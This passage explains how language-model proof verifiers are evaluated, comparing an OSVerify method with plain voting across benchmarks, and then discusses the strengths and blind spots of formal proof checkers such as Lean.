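Taking the maximum makes sense because one serious error invalidates a proof. But each proposed error adds a chance of rejecting a valid proof. If every valid proof drew five mistaken objections, each with an independent 2% chance of reaching the threshold, the system would reject about 10% of valid proofs. The validator's "minor" option and a high threshold reduce this risk.

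The method caps false rejects first because nobody rechecks what the system rejects, while a false accept only takes up an expert's reading time.

The paper used fairly weak models to imitate facing problems beyond a verifier's ability. The baseline was the plain voting on whole solutions described earlier, with 16 votes per proof. The table shows the share of invalid proofs rejected when the threshold is set to reject at most 5% of valid ones. FirstProof-Eval consists of 94 solutions to research-level problems released in 2026.

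| Model and method | Putnam | *Hard2Verify* | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| gpt-5-mini, voting | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

On the research-level problems, both models still passed about 40% of the invalid proofs when using OSVerify. But OSVerify can save experts a lot of time. If gpt-oss-120b kept its Putnam rates and one proof in fifty were valid, an expert would read about 33 proofs for each valid one after voting, and about 16 after OSVerify.

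OSVerify's advantage over plain voting seems to come from giving the model something specific to check. Extra compute doesn't explain it, since raising the number of votes from 16 to 64 barely changed voting's results, and OSVerify still did better when both methods used the same number of tokens.

The size of the gains is less certain because the thresholds come from the test proofs themselves. The test sets contain 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so a 5% cap on false rejections allows only two, one and one, and a single difficult proof can move the threshold.

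The Putnam results may also partly reflect style, because the valid proofs are official solutions while language models wrote the invalid ones. Training the validator improved the Putnam result by 19 points but slightly worsened the *Hard2Verify* result, where models wrote everything. The paper's explanation is that the untrained validator already caught nearly every *Hard2Verify* error that the first stage proposed. But the validator may have learned to favor proofs in the style of official solutions, since most of the objections it learned to dismiss were to valid Putnam proofs.

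With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main results survived after corrections. OSVerify also found an error that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 50 years. These reviews show that the method can find subtle errors, but the paper gives no count of false alarms, so it is unclear how much time experts need to separate them from real errors.

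### Formal proof checkers

A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a proof without using a score or threshold. If the checker's core software works correctly and the proof adds no unproved assumptions, the accept set contains only valid proofs of the formal statement. The checker is then a single point on the left edge of an ROC plot, where the FPR is zero, so sampling until it accepts a proof can reach a precision of 1.

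A formal proof checker can have a very low true positive rate (TPR) on proofs written in ordinary language, because somebody first has to translate them in full into formal language. A failed translation doesn't show that the original proof was wrong.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, 2026, and about 45% of them came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Readers of the other 400 or so have to rely on experts or on error-prone verifiers. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Lean would not accept a proof in which a step depended on a wrong sign, provided that the code covered that step and stated the intended result.

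Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the author meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a formula copied from a paper can have a different meaning there. If a theorem's assumptions accidentally contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them, and that proof, though valid, establishes nothing about the original question.

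Comparing a formal statement with the intended one is usually much less work than checking a long proof, because the statement and its definitions are short. In research mathematics, though, the definitions may also be long and new. The person or language model that makes this comparison can wrongly accept a statement, so the FPR for the original claim isn't zero even when it is zero for the formal statement.
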